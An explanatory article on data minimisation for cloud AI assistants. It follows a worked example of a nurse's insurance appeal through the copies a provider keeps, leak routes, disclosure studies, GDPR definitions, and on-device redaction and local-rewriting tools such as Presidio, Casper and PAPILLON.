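# Data minimisation for cloud AI assistants: filtering before upload, and user control over stored data

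## What a cloud assistant receives and keeps, and what data minimisation means

A cloud assistant, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, is an AI assistant whose model runs on its provider's servers. Anything a person types, pastes or uploads must therefore leave their device before the assistant can answer. ABC News' *AI chatbots and privacy* (2026) cites a June 2026 Pew Research Center study in which about half of American adults reported having used an AI tool. People use these assistants for medical and financial problems as well as for recipes and spreadsheets.

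Data minimisation means collecting, sending and keeping only the personal data that a stated purpose needs. European data protection law has contained the principle in some form since the 1990s. It works well for web forms, where a designer who has no use for dates of birth can delete that field. A chat box has no separate fields to delete, so the person typing decides what to include, usually in a hurry and without knowing which details the assistant will need.

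### One message and its copies

Suppose Joan Petrie, who lives in a town of about 6,000 people, types this into a cloud assistant: "I'm Joan Petrie, 52, a nurse at Carrow Valley Hospital. My insurer won't cover the infusions for my multiple sclerosis. My policy number is 4471-902-6. Please help me appeal." If she attaches a photograph of the refusal letter, she also sends her home address, her neurologist's name and a claim reference, perhaps without noticing them.

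Her browser encrypts the message before sending it, so anyone listening on the network can't read it. An ordinary model computes on plain text, so the provider's servers then decrypt the message, and more copies of it can be made from that point.

Joan's account record already holds her email address and perhaps her phone number and payment card, so even a message that doesn't name her is linked to her. A server log adds the time, her IP address and the type of device, and on some systems the text of the message. The chat history keeps the whole exchange so that she can reopen it on her phone.

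Another kind of stored data is assistant memory, the facts or summaries that the system draws from past conversations and reuses in later ones. Joan's entry might read "User is a nurse with multiple sclerosis and is disputing an insurance refusal." She would probably not have asked for it. In *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026) examined 2,050 memory entries from the donated histories of 80 ChatGPT users and found that only 4% followed an explicit request to remember something. According to OpenAI's documentation, the company trains ChatGPT not to save sensitive facts such as health information unprompted, yet 35% of the participants had health details in memory.

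Zaman and Hoque (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, found nearly the same split in 7,051 entries belonging to 766 users in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. The system had saved about 95% of them without a user request. Both teams identified requests by trigger words such as "remember" and "store", so they would have missed some with unusual wording, but too few to change the result much. Both also studied an older version of the feature. OpenAI has since introduced a background process it calls "dreaming", which builds memory from many conversations at once.

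Safety review can produce another copy of a conversation. Automated filters scan conversations for signs of abuse or danger, and a flagged conversation may go to a human reviewer. Joan's message is unlikely to be flagged, but if it were, the provider might keep it for longer than usual. ABC News notes that the policies for ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini allow this. The companies behind all three also say they train models on users' conversations, though users can switch off some of this in settings. Jennifer King, a privacy researcher at Stanford, told ABC News that outsiders don't really know what data the companies remove or how they clean it before training.

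The last copies are held by companies other than the assistant's provider. Joan can create them by letting the assistant send the finished letter through her email account, or by typing her message in a browser where a grammar checker is running. *Privacy Considerations with AI Tools*, a guide from the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, gives Grammarly as an example of a familiar add-on that gradually became an AI product and now stores much of what its users type. It also warns that Adobe Acrobat's AI features can send the contents of a private PDF to the cloud without the user quite intending it. Each of these companies has its own privacy practices, and Joan's settings in the assistant don't apply to them.

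A week later she wins her appeal and deletes the chat. It disappears from her screen at once, and the provider erases its stored copy after a retention period that varies by company. The memory entry, a flagged copy, a training set and the sent email each have their own rules.

### How a copy reaches someone else

Breaches are the obvious danger. *Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026) describes a test in which the security company Dragos seeded two million prompts with canary tokens, which are fake secrets that raise an alarm when anyone uses them. The company found three provider breaches, theft of prompts, and services that ignored customers' zero-retention settings. A summary of the test, *Researchers fed AI 2 million secrets. Strangers used them* (BagheeraAltered, 2026), reports that third parties opened the planted web addresses and used the planted cloud credentials. It adds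 that some providers on inference marketplaces, where many companies offer to run models for customers, had gained unauthorised access to customer prompts. The marketplace finding matters most for people who reach a model through an intermediary, often without knowing it.

Carelessness can expose data just as an attack can. *302.ai Data Leak Exposes Private Chats and 17.6M Files* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that the AI platform 302.ai exposed 17.6 million files, including business documents and private AI chats. More than 144,000 of the chat logs contained personal information, according to Tech Times UK's *AI Data Leak Exposes 22.7TB of Files* (2026), though nobody had confirmed malicious access. The 302.ai case therefore shows that the data was accessible, whereas in the Dragos test someone demonstrably got in and tried the credentials.

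Other routes need no intruder:

- **Staff and contractor review.** In August 2025 contract workers told Business Insider that they saw real names, phone numbers and other personal details in the conversations with Meta's assistant that they had the job of grading.
- **Court demand.** In May 2025 a US judge ordered OpenAI to preserve chats, including ones that users had deleted, for a copyright suit by the New York Times.
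- **Accidental public sharing.** In the summer of 2025 search engines listed thousands of ChatGPT conversations. Their owners had created a link to share and ticked a box that made it discoverable, and many seem not to have grasped what the box did. OpenAI withdrew the option.
- **Profiling.** Since December 2025 Meta has used people's conversations with its assistant, in most countries, to help choose the advertising they see.
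- **Reproduction from training.** A model can memorise passages of its training data and repeat them to a stranger. Milad Nasr and colleagues extracted such passages from ChatGPT in 2023, personal contact details among them. The evidence here comes from deliberate attacks in research settings, and it is weaker than for the other routes: it does not include a patient whose private chat turned up in another user's answer.

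Unlike the rest, profiling is done by the company Joan chose to write to, using data she sent willingly. Sending less data would help her here, but better security would not.

### What people disclose

Joan's message is not unusual. *Trust No Bot* (Mireshghallah, Antoniak and colleagues, 2024), the best-known early study to measure such disclosures, examined 5,000 English-language conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chats that people agreed to share in return for free access to OpenAI's models. A commercial detector from Microsoft flagged personal identifiers in 48% of the translation conversations and 16% of those about editing code. Hardly anyone thinks of themselves as confiding when they paste in a whole letter to have it translated, or a code file with the author's email address at the top to get a bug fixed.

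The same study found that almost 15% of queries touched on sensitive topics outside a detector's categories, such as sexual preferences or drug use. One user asked how much cannabis to put in a glass of milk, which reveals a drug habit but contains no name or number to detect.

WildChat required no account, so it may have attracted people with something to hide. It also contains a lot of fiction, and a detector cannot distinguish a neighbour's name from a fictional character's. This makes the study's overall figure (some identifier in over 70% of queries) hard to interpret.

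Later researchers have used complete chat histories that ordinary users exported and donated. For *Bowling with ChatGPT*, Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) collected 825,000 exchanges from 300 people in the United States and four European countries. Personal data appeared in 35% of conversations and 22% of individual exchanges. It appeared in 51% of conversations about health, and in more than half of those about drafting emails or job hunting. The share of participants revealing something personal rose from 60% to 70% early in the data to above 90% later. The team recruited only people with at least 100 conversations, so light users presumably disclose less. GPT-4o labelled the data and matched human judgement on personal data 79% of the time, which is accurate enough to show a rough level and a trend.

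Zaman and Garimella (2026), in *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, found personal information in 34.5% of 1.24 million ChatGPT messages from donors in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. This is well above the 22% of exchanges in Karnam and colleagues' data, but that study used categories from European law, while Zaman and Garimella used a list of twenty kinds of information, including habits and moods.

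In their breakdown, 25% of flagged messages concerned a job or education, 19% lifestyle and habits, and 12% a person's mental state or personality. Personal identifiers accounted for 2%. That figure is probably too low, because Zaman and Hoque, who evidently drew on the same donors, describe software that stripped names and phone numbers from the files on arrival. Even so, most of what people reveal about themselves in these logs describes their circumstances, and a search for names and numbers will miss it.

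Zaman and Hoque analysed 179,057 conversations and found health information in 21% of them. This category is broad, and the most common kind was someone's age, sex or occupation, given as background to a health question. Their classifier rated only 3.6% of all conversations as a high or extreme privacy risk. Joan's case, with a diagnosis and a named hospital in one paragraph, would belong in that smaller group.

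### The legal terms

The usual definition of data minimisation comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law. Under Article 5(1)(c), personal data must be "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary" for the purposes of the processing. Article 5(1)(e) limits how long a company may keep data in a form that identifies people. In everyday use, "data minimisation" covers both requirements.

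Which data the assistant needs therefore depends on the purpose. To draft an appeal, it needs Joan's diagnosis, the treatment and the insurer's reason for refusing. It doesn't need her name or policy number, which she can type into the finished letter herself. Her age and employer also seem unnecessary, although if her insurance comes through the hospital, her employer might affect which appeal rules apply. Neither Joan nor a piece of software can always tell in advance which details will matter. And if the stated purpose is "improving our models", almost any text is arguably relevant.

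The GDPR's duty to minimise data falls on the company, not on the person typing. As an American customer, Joan may have no claim under the GDPR. HIPAA, the US health privacy law, binds her hospital and her insurer but generally not a chatbot company she uses as a consumer. She mostly has to minimise her data herself or rely on the product's design to do it.

Her name and policy number are direct identifiers because each can identify her by itself. Her age, job, employer and diagnosis are indirect identifiers, which many people share but which can single someone out in combination. If Carrow Valley Hospital employs forty nurses and three of them are in their early fifties, the diagnosis is enough for any colleague to identify her. Health information is also one of the "special categories" of data that Article 9(1) of the GDPR protects more strictly.

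The GDPR covers pseudonymous data but not anonymous data. Suppose software on Joan's laptop replaces her name with [NAME1] and her hospital with [HOSPITAL1], and keeps the list of replacements there. The result is pseudonymous, because someone with the list can reverse it, and Recital 26 treats such data as personal. Data are anonymous only when nobody can identify the person by means "reasonably likely to be used", taking into account cost, time and available technology. Those means include singling a person out. Deleting the list would therefore not make the text anonymous if it still described a 52-year-old nurse with multiple sclerosis in one small town.

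In September 2025 the EU's Court of Justice refined this in *EDPS v SRB*. It held that pseudonymised data can be personal for the party that holds the key but not for a recipient who has no reasonable way to identify anyone. A provider with Joan's email address and payment card on file would struggle to argue that it can't identify her.

Zaman and Garimella argue that people who hold chat logs too readily treat them as anonymous once names and explicit self-descriptions are removed. In their experiment, a language model inferred users' countries and genders from the remaining text. This undermines that assumption, but it doesn't name anyone, so it doesn't settle whether the logs are legally anonymous.

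### How to score a detector

Any tool that removes personal information has to find it first, and researchers grade the finding with three numbers. Suppose a batch of messages like Joan's contains 20 sensitive details. A detector flags 16 passages, and 12 of those really are sensitive. Recall is the share of sensitive items that it found: 12 out of 20, or 0.60. Precision is the share of its detections that were right: 12 out of 16, or 0.75. F1 combines the two in a single score, their harmonic mean, which drops sharply if either one is low:

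F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.75 × 0.60 ÷ 1.35 ≈ 0.67

This single score can mislead when the goal is privacy. A more sensitive detector that flags 25 passages and gets 15 right has a recall of 0.75, a precision of 0.60 and exactly the same F1. But it lets 5 details through instead of 8, and blanks out 10 harmless passages instead of 4. Someone in Joan's position would usually prefer it, as long as the assistant could still make sense of her request.

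The same measures can be used to evaluate an attacker. When the model in Zaman and Garimella's experiment predicted that a user lived in Pakistan, it was right 98% of the time, but it identified only 53% of the users who lived there, giving an F1 of 0.69.

Recall also depends on what the testers decided to count. A detector could score 1.00 on a test of names, phone numbers and account numbers and still pass the question about cannabis milk to the cloud.

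Developers and researchers take four approaches to this problem. Software on Joan's device can redact her details, or replace them with vaguer or false ones, before the message leaves. A smaller, local model on her own machine can do part of the work and send the cloud only what the rest of the task needs. The provider can let her see, edit and delete what it stores, and choose how long it is kept. Finally, encryption can keep the provider from reading her data. Stored conversations can be encrypted with keys that only Joan holds, and the model can run in a trusted execution environment, a sealed area of a processor or server designed to keep its operator from seeing inside.

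## Remove sensitive details before they leave the device

Software on Joan's laptop can remove her name and policy number from the message before the browser sends it. Those details then don't appear in any copy the provider keeps, from the server log to the memory entry, so nobody can steal them from the provider, demand them from it in court or train a model on them.

Filtering on the device also makes users less dependent on the provider's promises. Personal information on a remote server stays "subject to breach, subpoena, or policy change" (Jathanna, 2026, *SurrogateShield*). A provider could offer to strip out names on arrival, but Joan would then be trusting the company that gains from keeping them. *Casper* (Chong, Yao and colleagues, 2024) rejected that design for this reason. Joan can check a local filter herself. Osaurus, a Mac app for chatting with local and cloud models, has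 such a filter, and its guide, *Privacy Filter*, describes a screen where users can read the exact text that went out.

Filtering also protects Joan's details from recipients she doesn't know about. *Tracking Conversations* (2026), a study of trackers on chatbot sites, found that the assistant Genspark put the user's whole prompt in the web address of an embedded Google map, so Google received it too. Joan could have read every privacy setting and missed this. If a filter had replaced her name, Google would have received the replacement.

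The argument covers only the details that the software finds, and no single method finds them all.

### Patterns, names and instructions

The simplest detectors match patterns of characters, which programmers describe with regular expressions. An email address, for example, has an @ sign followed by a domain. Card numbers are harder to detect because order numbers and parcel codes are also long strings of digits. But card numbers have a built-in check against typing errors, the Luhn algorithm, which can help a detector tell them apart.

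Payment companies publish 4012 8888 8888 1881 as a test card number. To check it, the software doubles every second digit, starting with the second from the right, and subtracts 9 from any result above 9.

| Digits | 4012 | 8888 | 8888 | 1881 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After doubling | 8, 0, 2, 2 | 7, 8, 7, 8 | 7, 8, 7, 8 | 2, 8, 7, 1 |
| Sum | 12 | 30 | 30 | 18 |

The total is 90, which passes because it is a multiple of 10. Changing any one digit would make the number fail. Random digits pass one time in ten, so the check removes about 90% of false alarms. Microsoft's *Credit card number*, a page about its data-protection software for companies, lists the Luhn check as a requirement for every match.

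This precision comes with some loss of recall. If Joan mistypes one digit of her card, the number fails the check and a strict detector lets it through. A thief who knew that one digit was wrong would have only 16 possible corrections to try. *Reversible Pseudonymisation of Documents Sent to External LLMs* (Beskorovainyi, 2026) gives this as a reason to test detectors on numbers that have a wrong digit, have dots between the digits or are spelt out in words.

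Joan's policy number has no public format, since insurers choose their own. Microsoft's *PII entities supported by Presidio* lists what Presidio, the company's widely used open-source detector, can recognise. The list includes card numbers, email addresses and about thirty country-specific numbers, but not insurance policy numbers. Somebody would have to add a rule for those, such as "digits and hyphens close to the word *policy*". Loose rules like this produce false matches. Microsoft's example is a driver's licence number, which could be any nine digits.

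Names have no fixed shape either, so detectors find them with named-entity recognition, in which a model learns from sentences where people have marked the names. The model splits new text into words or parts of words, labels each as belonging to a person, a place, an organisation or none of these, and joins neighbouring pieces that have the same label. In Joan's message, it should mark "Joan Petrie" as a person and "Carrow Valley Hospital" as an organisation, helped by surrounding words such as "I'm" and "a nurse at".

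Presidio combines both methods. Microsoft's *Presidio Analyzer* describes a set of "recognizers" that run over the same text, each responsible for one or more kinds of detail. Some match patterns, while others use the names that a language-processing library, spaCy by default, finds in the text. Presidio then uses nearby words to improve doubtful matches, so nine digits after "passport" score higher than nine digits alone. Each match has a type, a position and a confidence score, and the programmer chooses the score at which the software acts.

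Presidio is also limited by what it is designed to detect. Microsoft defines an entity as text that can "directly identify an individual". The software also flags some indirect identifiers, including places, dates and nationalities, but its list doesn't cover "nurse" or "multiple sclerosis".

A local language model can follow a broader instruction. The software gives it the message and a set of categories, with an instruction to list every passage that fits one. *Disclose with Care* (2026), a study of interview chatbots, contains such a prompt. Its health category includes medical conditions and health insurance information, which would cover Joan's diagnosis and her policy number. *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?* (2026) reproduces the instructions for another tool, OpenAnonymity's scrubber. They add employers, project names and passwords, and require the model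 to remove the writer's "personal fingerprint" while keeping the tone. Language models are slower than the older methods, and they can skip an item or list one that isn't in the text. The software package for Presidio (2026) now supports language models alongside its older recognizers.

### Casper, an early browser filter

In 2024 Chong and colleagues combined all three methods in Casper, a Chrome extension for ChatGPT's website. Casper first checked each message against ten patterns, for items such as phone numbers, and against any words the user had added. It then used a small model to look for names. Finally, it used Llama 3, a general language model with 8 billion parameters, to judge whether the message touched on a sensitive topic, such as medicine or law.

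Casper replaced the sensitive details its first two layers found. It could only warn the user about a sensitive topic, because the message might contain nothing to replace. In the team's example, "I feel dizzy and nauseous in the morning at the 10th week" reveals a pregnancy without using a name or a medical term.

The local model had trouble separating Casper's question from the user's when it received whole messages, so Casper sent it only the nouns. Accuracy was 96.6% when Casper asked about one topic at a time and 32.4% when a question combined several.

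Chong and colleagues tested Casper on 4,000 prompts written by GPT-4 Turbo:

| Prompts | Flagged when the item was present | Flagged when it was absent |
|---|---|---|
| Names, addresses and companies | 98.5% | 13.3% |
| Medical topics | 96.6% | 4.2% |
| Legal topics | 83.2% | 5.8% |

For names, this works out to a recall of 0.985 and a precision of about 0.88. But the prompts were easy, because most were about 15 tokens long (a token is a word or part of one) and those with a personal detail generally had just one. A typical one is "What are some networking tips for professionals in Wright-Sweeney?" Beskorovainyi's British test documents, such as contracts and hospital discharge summaries, contain about 26 details each. A detector that caught each detail with 98.5% probability, independently of the others, would catch all 26 in only about two-thirds of the documents.

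Casper also needed about 6 GB of memory and took up to 2.5 seconds for a short prompt and 22.5 seconds for one of about 1,000 tokens. Detectors have since become smaller. Osaurus offers a 37 MB detector for names, addresses, dates and passwords, or the 2.8 GB OpenAI Privacy Filter, but neither recognises topics.

### Redaction, abstraction and substitution

Once the software has found a detail, it can replace it in one of three ways.

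| Original | Redaction | Abstraction | Substitution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joan Petrie | [NAME1] | the patient | Helen Marsh |
| 52 | [AGE1] | in my fifties | 49 |
| Carrow Valley Hospital | [HOSPITAL1] | a hospital | Eastmoor General Hospital |
| 4471-902-6 | [POLICY1] | my policy number | 8130-557-2 |

Redaction is the easiest to check. Joan can see what was removed, and if the software fails to put her name back, "[NAME1]" at the bottom of the letter is hard to overlook. Jathanna objects that placeholders make a request less coherent, which makes the answer worse. *The Cloud Sees PERSON, You See Your Name*, a developer's account of a filter in the app Monadic Chat, argues instead that for drafting, translating or summarising, the model needs only a marker showing that a person's name was there.

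Abstraction suits indirect identifiers best, because it can keep the part of a detail that the task needs. "In my fifties" still gives Joan's approximate age. *P2Skill* (2026) uses a local model to paraphrase requests, replacing a name with a role, such as "the applicant", and an employer with a type of employer, such as "a software firm". Rescriber, a research browser extension, lets the user choose between abstraction and redaction. But abstractions are hard to reverse. If the answer mentions "a hospital", the software can't determine whether that means Joan's employer or the hospital where she has her infusions.

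Substitution keeps the message natural to read. In *Anonymous-by-Construction* (2026), local models replace names, numbers and dates with made-up ones of the same type. If the detector misses a real name, the false names around it make it somewhat harder to identify as real. But false names that look real are also easy to overlook if the software fails to restore the originals, so Joan might post an appeal signed "Helen Marsh".

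*Veil-Then-Reveal* (Elmahallawy, Shaaban and Carroll, 2026) shows how software can produce the false details. For a phone or card number, the software uses format-preserving encryption, which turns digits into other digits with a secret key and leaves spaces and hyphens in place. The key alone is enough to recover the original number. For a name, the software uses a key to pick a replacement from a long list and records the pair on the device. Each session has a new key, so Joan becomes Helen Marsh in one chat and someone else in the next. The provider can't link the two chats by name but can still link them through her account. The disguise is also imperfect, because only 8.5% of the false card numbers were valid, close to the one in ten that would pass the Luhn check by chance.

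### The round trip

Reversible redaction of Joan's message takes five steps, all but the cloud model's own work on her laptop.

1. **Detect.** Named-entity recognition finds "Joan Petrie" and "Carrow Valley Hospital". A custom rule finds "4471-902-6".
2. **Build a table.** The software records [NAME1] = Joan Petrie, [HOSPITAL1] = Carrow Valley Hospital and [POLICY1] = 4471-902-6.
3. **Send.** The provider receives "I'm [NAME1], 52, a nurse at [HOSPITAL1]. My insurer won't cover the infusions for my multiple sclerosis. My policy number is [POLICY1]. Please help me appeal."
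4. **Receive.** The model drafts a letter that begins "I am writing about policy [POLICY1]" and ends "Yours faithfully, [NAME1]".
5. **Restore.** The software looks up each placeholder in the table and puts the original back, so Joan reads a finished letter with her own name on it.

The table has to keep the same label for the same value throughout a chat. If Joan's next message mentions the hospital again, its name must be replaced with [HOSPITAL1], or the model will treat it as a different hospital. Osaurus keeps labels consistent within a chat and starts a new table for the next one.

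The table also lists everything Joan wanted to hide, so how it is stored matters. Osaurus and Monadic Chat keep it in memory and lose it when the app or conversation closes. Jathanna's software stores it encrypted for each conversation, so the user can return to an old chat, but the list stays on the disk.

Osaurus adds a review between the second and third steps. The user sees each detected item beside a preview of the outgoing message and can allow items that were flagged by mistake. The app blocks the message if the name detector fails to load or if a last scan still finds personal details. That scan reruns only the built-in pattern checks, so it wouldn't catch a name the detector had missed.

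### Where the round trip breaks

Language models don't always copy a placeholder exactly. Beskorovainyi had two local models write summaries and reply letters from 190 British documents, 760 answers in all. The models altered 65 placeholders, but the software restored all of them because it allows for changes such as a missing bracket. The scoring program counted one failure in the whole British test, which was a scoring error.

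Russian was harder because the endings of Russian names change with the grammar. With the worse of the two models, only 94.6% of name placeholders came back in the right form. A typical error turned the surname Kharitonov into "Kharitony", a plural. Because letters repeat names, about a quarter of the Russian answers had at least one name wrong. Beskorovainyi wrote both the software and the program that generated the test documents, so the English result is probably a best case. The Russian failure is more convincing because it counts against the author's own tool.

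A program that matches placeholders leniently might match an invented one to a real secret and insert the secret in the wrong place. Models sometimes do invent placeholders. In Beskorovainyi's test, they wrote [ORG_2] in replies to documents that named only one organisation. *PromptGraph* (Gu, Wan and colleagues, 2026) therefore restores a placeholder only if it matches an entry in the table and passes further checks. It leaves anything else unchanged, so the user sometimes has to fix a harmless typing variation by hand.

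A model may also leave a detail out of its answer. In tests by Elmahallawy and colleagues, three models repeated between 42% and 80% of the substitutes they received, and the software restored every one that they repeated. A low repetition rate is weak evidence of a problem with the filter, because an answer doesn't need every detail in the question. With one of the models, 38.2% of the original values reached the user when the filter was on, compared with 38.4% when the researchers sent the text unprotected.

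Names are also harder to hide when they appear in more than one form. The refusal letter might call Joan "Mrs Petrie" in the greeting and "Petrie, J." in the reference line. In Beskorovainyi's test, GLiNER Guard, one of the better detectors, hid a full name but missed a later short form with a title, which gives the name away. If the software catches both forms but labels them differently, the model may write about them as two people. Giving every "Petrie" the same label would be worse if the letter also named Joan's husband. Beskorovainyi's software hides each known name wherever it appears and gives an ambiguous mention a separate label to avoid mixing people up, even if this makes the answer clumsy.

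Filtering is hardest when the answer depends on the hidden value. One of the prompts that Casper wrongly flagged was "What is the capital of France?" If Casper replaced France with Peru, the model would answer "The capital of Peru is Lima", and Casper would then change this to "The capital of France is Lima". Chong and colleagues argue that false alarms do little harm because Casper restores the originals afterwards, but here restoring the original makes the answer wrong. Joan would have the same problem if she asked which appeal rules apply to staff at her hospital. The Monadic Chat developer recommends switching the filter off for such a session, but that exposes everything else in it too. Osaurus would let her release only the hospital's name, which exposes less.

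A better solution for dates is to shift them all by the same number of days. Suppose the insurer's letter is dated 3 March 2026 and allows 180 days for an appeal. The software moves the date back 100 days, to 23 November 2025. The model adds 180 days and answers 22 May 2026, which the software moves forward 100 days to the right deadline, 30 August. Elmahallawy and colleagues tested this on 97 documents with two dates each. The dates the model calculated came back correct 97.9% of the time when all dates moved together, and never when the software scrambled each date separately. The software also had to shift today's date, or the model confused past and future.

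### Where the filter can sit

The same filter can run in several places, which differ in what they cover and in who gets to read the original message.

| Place | What it covers | Who can read the original |
|---|---|---|
| Browser extension | Supported chat websites in one browser | The extension |
| Chat app | Messages sent from that app | The app |
| Operating system | Potentially every app | The system's maker, if the software reports back |
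| Company proxy | AI services used on work devices | The employer |

An extension lets Joan keep using the website she knows, but the browser limits what it can do. Chrome allowed the Casper extension to block a message but not to change it as it was sent, so users had to press Control-Enter to clean the text first and Control-Shift to see the answer with their details restored. An extension that can read a chat page can also steal data from it. *Malicious GenAI Chrome Extensions* (2025) analysed 29 harmful AI-themed extensions. One of them, Supersonic AI, posed as an email assistant for Gmail and Outlook and extracted data from the pages. Someone looking for a privacy filter could easily install a similar extension.

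A chat app controls the whole exchange, so it can remove sensitive details from every message and restore them in every answer without extra keystrokes. It doesn't protect messages the user types into ChatGPT in a browser.

An operating-system filter could in principle cover both. It would have to work through the keyboard or the clipboard, because apps normally encrypt their messages before handing them to the network. It would also have to restore the removed details in the answer inside another company's app, which is probably harder.

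A company proxy is a server that carries staff traffic to the internet. It can read encrypted messages if the employer has installed its own security certificate on work devices, and it applies one set of rules to everyone. Thoughtworks (2026), a software consultancy, has used Presidio in companies that connect to language models under strict data-sharing rules, and warns that Presidio isn't foolproof. A proxy protects the employer's secrets better than the employee's. If Joan wrote her appeal at work, the proxy could reveal her diagnosis to the hospital that employs her.

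### What bypasses the filter

Joan's photograph of the refusal letter contains more identifying details than her message, and most text filters would send it unchanged. Osaurus doesn't check images or audio and advises users to remove such attachments. Joan could instead extract the text from the photograph on her laptop, filter it, and send only the filtered text. Osaurus also skips computer code by default, so it doesn't filter out personal details in a pasted program.

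Transcribed speech needs special handling. A transcript may spell out a phone number as "four one five, five five five", which an ordinary pattern won't match. Osaurus converts runs of seven or more spoken digits into numerals before checking them. During a live voice call from a phone, reading out every detection would be tedious, so the app offers to hide them all automatically or to turn the filter off for that call. An assistant that accepts audio directly receives the user's voice as well as their words.

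A filter on a laptop doesn't cover connected accounts. If Joan links her email to a cloud assistant, the provider's servers can fetch her messages straight from the email company, without going through her laptop. The filter also can't remove details from data the provider already has, such as Joan's account record and memory entry.

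## Send the cloud only what the task needs

A filter that works from a fixed list treats each kind of detail the same way in every message. Huang, Cao and Yang (2026) object in *Need to Know* that the same detail can be essential to one request and useless in another. "I'm allergic to peanuts" helps the assistant suggest hiking snacks, but in a request for a Python script that renames files, it only gives the provider information about the writer's health. Likewise, Joan needs to include her diagnosis in her appeal but not in a request for help with a spreadsheet.

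A filter that uses a fixed list of what to hide can let through sensitive details that the task doesn't need and remove details that the answer depends on. *PrivScope* (Seeam, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a request to order two cakes from Alice's Bakery. A filter that hides names might hide the bakery's name, which is needed to place the order.

### Contextual integrity

This objection rests on contextual integrity, a theory that the privacy scholar Helen Nissenbaum set out in 2004. Under this theory, a flow of information is proper if it fits the norms of the setting where it takes place. Joan loses no privacy when she tells her neurologist things that she wouldn't tell her manager, but she would lose some if the neurologist told the manager.

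The theory describes any flow by five elements:

| Element | In Joan's request |
|---|---|
| Sender | Joan |
| Recipient | The assistant's provider |
| Subject | Joan, and the neurologist named in her letter |
| Type of information | A diagnosis and a treatment |
| Transmission principle | Use it only to draft the appeal |

The transmission principle is the condition under which information is shared. *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots*, a 2025 study of what people find acceptable, tests four such conditions for chatbot data: anonymity, confidentiality, consent, and getting something in return.

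*When Is Disclosing Private Conversations with AI to the State Justified?* (2026) explains that changing even one element of an information flow creates a different flow, which needs its own justification. *Beyond Disclosure* (2026) describes a user who shares medical information to get health advice, and an assistant that later draws on it while drafting an email to a colleague. Assistant memory makes this kind of transfer easy, but the new use breaks the norms under which the user disclosed the information, even though the information and its subject are the same.

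The type of information still matters under contextual integrity. In *Countering Privacy Nihilism*, Engelmann and Nissenbaum (2025) treat it as one factor among several. They reject the view that data categories have become pointless because AI can infer "everything from everything", which they think exaggerates what AI can infer. On their account, a policy number is still worth flagging, but the flag alone isn't enough to decide whether to send it.

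Contextual integrity has weaknesses. *What's Privacy Good for?* (2025) raises the objection that the theory takes its norms from existing practice, so it gives no basis for criticising a harmful practice that has become normal. If everyone pastes medical letters into chatbots, the norm may come to permit it. Software also needs a way to identify the norms, and people often disagree about them, as *Say Something Else* (2026) points out. *Privacy in Context Is Being Overlooked in the Age of General-Purpose LLMs* (2026) calls contextual integrity a "distant ideal" for prompts.

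Engineers have mostly replaced the norms of contextual integrity with a simpler test of whether the task needs the detail. Huang and colleagues use this test and concede that it simplifies the theory. In one of their examples, a user asks how to tell a partner about their father's schizophrenia, and adds that they are out of work and running through their savings. The software keeps the diagnosis, because the question makes no sense without it, and removes the details about work and savings. But the diagnosis belongs to the father, who may not have agreed to share it. The test ignores this, though contextual integrity would take it into account.

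### PAPILLON: a local model writes the request

Deciding what a task needs requires some understanding of the task, so these systems run a language model on the user's device. That local model could do the whole task, but it is usually weaker than the best cloud models. *PAPILLON* (Li, Raghuram and colleagues, 2024) therefore has it query a stronger model without sending the user's message.

The system has two parts, which run on the same local model with different instructions. The prompt creator reads the user's message and writes a new request for the cloud model. The information aggregator then combines the cloud model's answer with the original message to produce the final text. The aggregator has no placeholders to restore, because the original message contains the real details.

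One user wanted a formal email applying for a job as a processor at Wipro in Noida, India. PAPILLON sent the cloud model a request for an email to a company's human resources department about a processor job in operations. The local model could add the company's name and the city afterwards.

Li and colleagues tested the system on 237 real messages from WildChat, mostly job applications, financial text and quoted emails. They used GPT-4o-mini as the cloud model and the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 as the local one. A language model judged whether each answer was at least as good as ChatGPT's original answer, and how many of the personal details in the message had reached the cloud.

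| Set-up | Answers at least as good | Personal details sent |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud model, original message | 88.2% | 100% |
| Cloud model, redacted message | 77.2% | 0% |
| Local model alone | 81.5% | 0% |
| PAPILLON | 85.5% | 7.5% |

Redaction lowered quality by 11 points, which supports the complaint against fixed lists. But the local model alone did better than the cloud model with redacted text, and it came within 4 points of PAPILLON while sending nothing. On 237 messages, 4 points is about nine answers. Human raters agreed with the quality judge only 65% to 71% of the time, so the 4-point difference is weak evidence that consulting the cloud was worth the leak. The case for consulting it is stronger when the gap between the local and cloud models is wider, and both have improved since 2024.

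The local model also has to be good enough to write the request. With a 1-billion-parameter model, PAPILLON sent 39.3% of the personal details and matched the original answers only 58.0% of the time. Even the best version sometimes sent a request that didn't fit the task. For example, when asked to rewrite an email, it once sent the cloud a question about cheap ways to travel.

### Training the rewriting step

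PAPILLON relies on carefully chosen instructions, and its leakage score counts only explicit personal details. Huang and colleagues instead trained a local model to tell needed details from unneeded ones. For this, they built a set of 3,167 requests in which every sensitive passage is marked as needed or unneeded.

For most of these requests, software first chose which details the task would need and which it wouldn't, and a language model then wrote a message containing both. A second model sorted the details in each message again, and the team kept only the messages where its sorting matched the original. The team also added 345 real WildChat messages and 950 medical exam questions with irrelevant personal details inserted.

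During training, a model with 3 billion parameters wrote eight versions of each message. A program scored every version, and training made the better ones more likely. A version that let through any unneeded sensitive detail scored −1. Otherwise the score was:

score = (share of needed details kept)^α × length factor

The exponent α lies between 0 and 1, so the first few details kept add the most to the score. The length factor is 1 up to a target length and then shrinks, which stops the model from padding its text to cover more details. Suppose Joan's message has four needed details, and a version keeps three of them but runs 10% over the target. With α at 0.5, it scores 0.75^0.5 × e^(−0.1), or about 0.78. If it also mentions her employer, which the task doesn't need, it scores −1.

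Both parts of the score mattered. Removing the penalty for leaks raised the share of rewritten general requests that contained a leak from 8.0% to 49.7%. Removing the reward for keeping needed details reduced the share of those details kept in medical questions from 71.0% to 29.9%.

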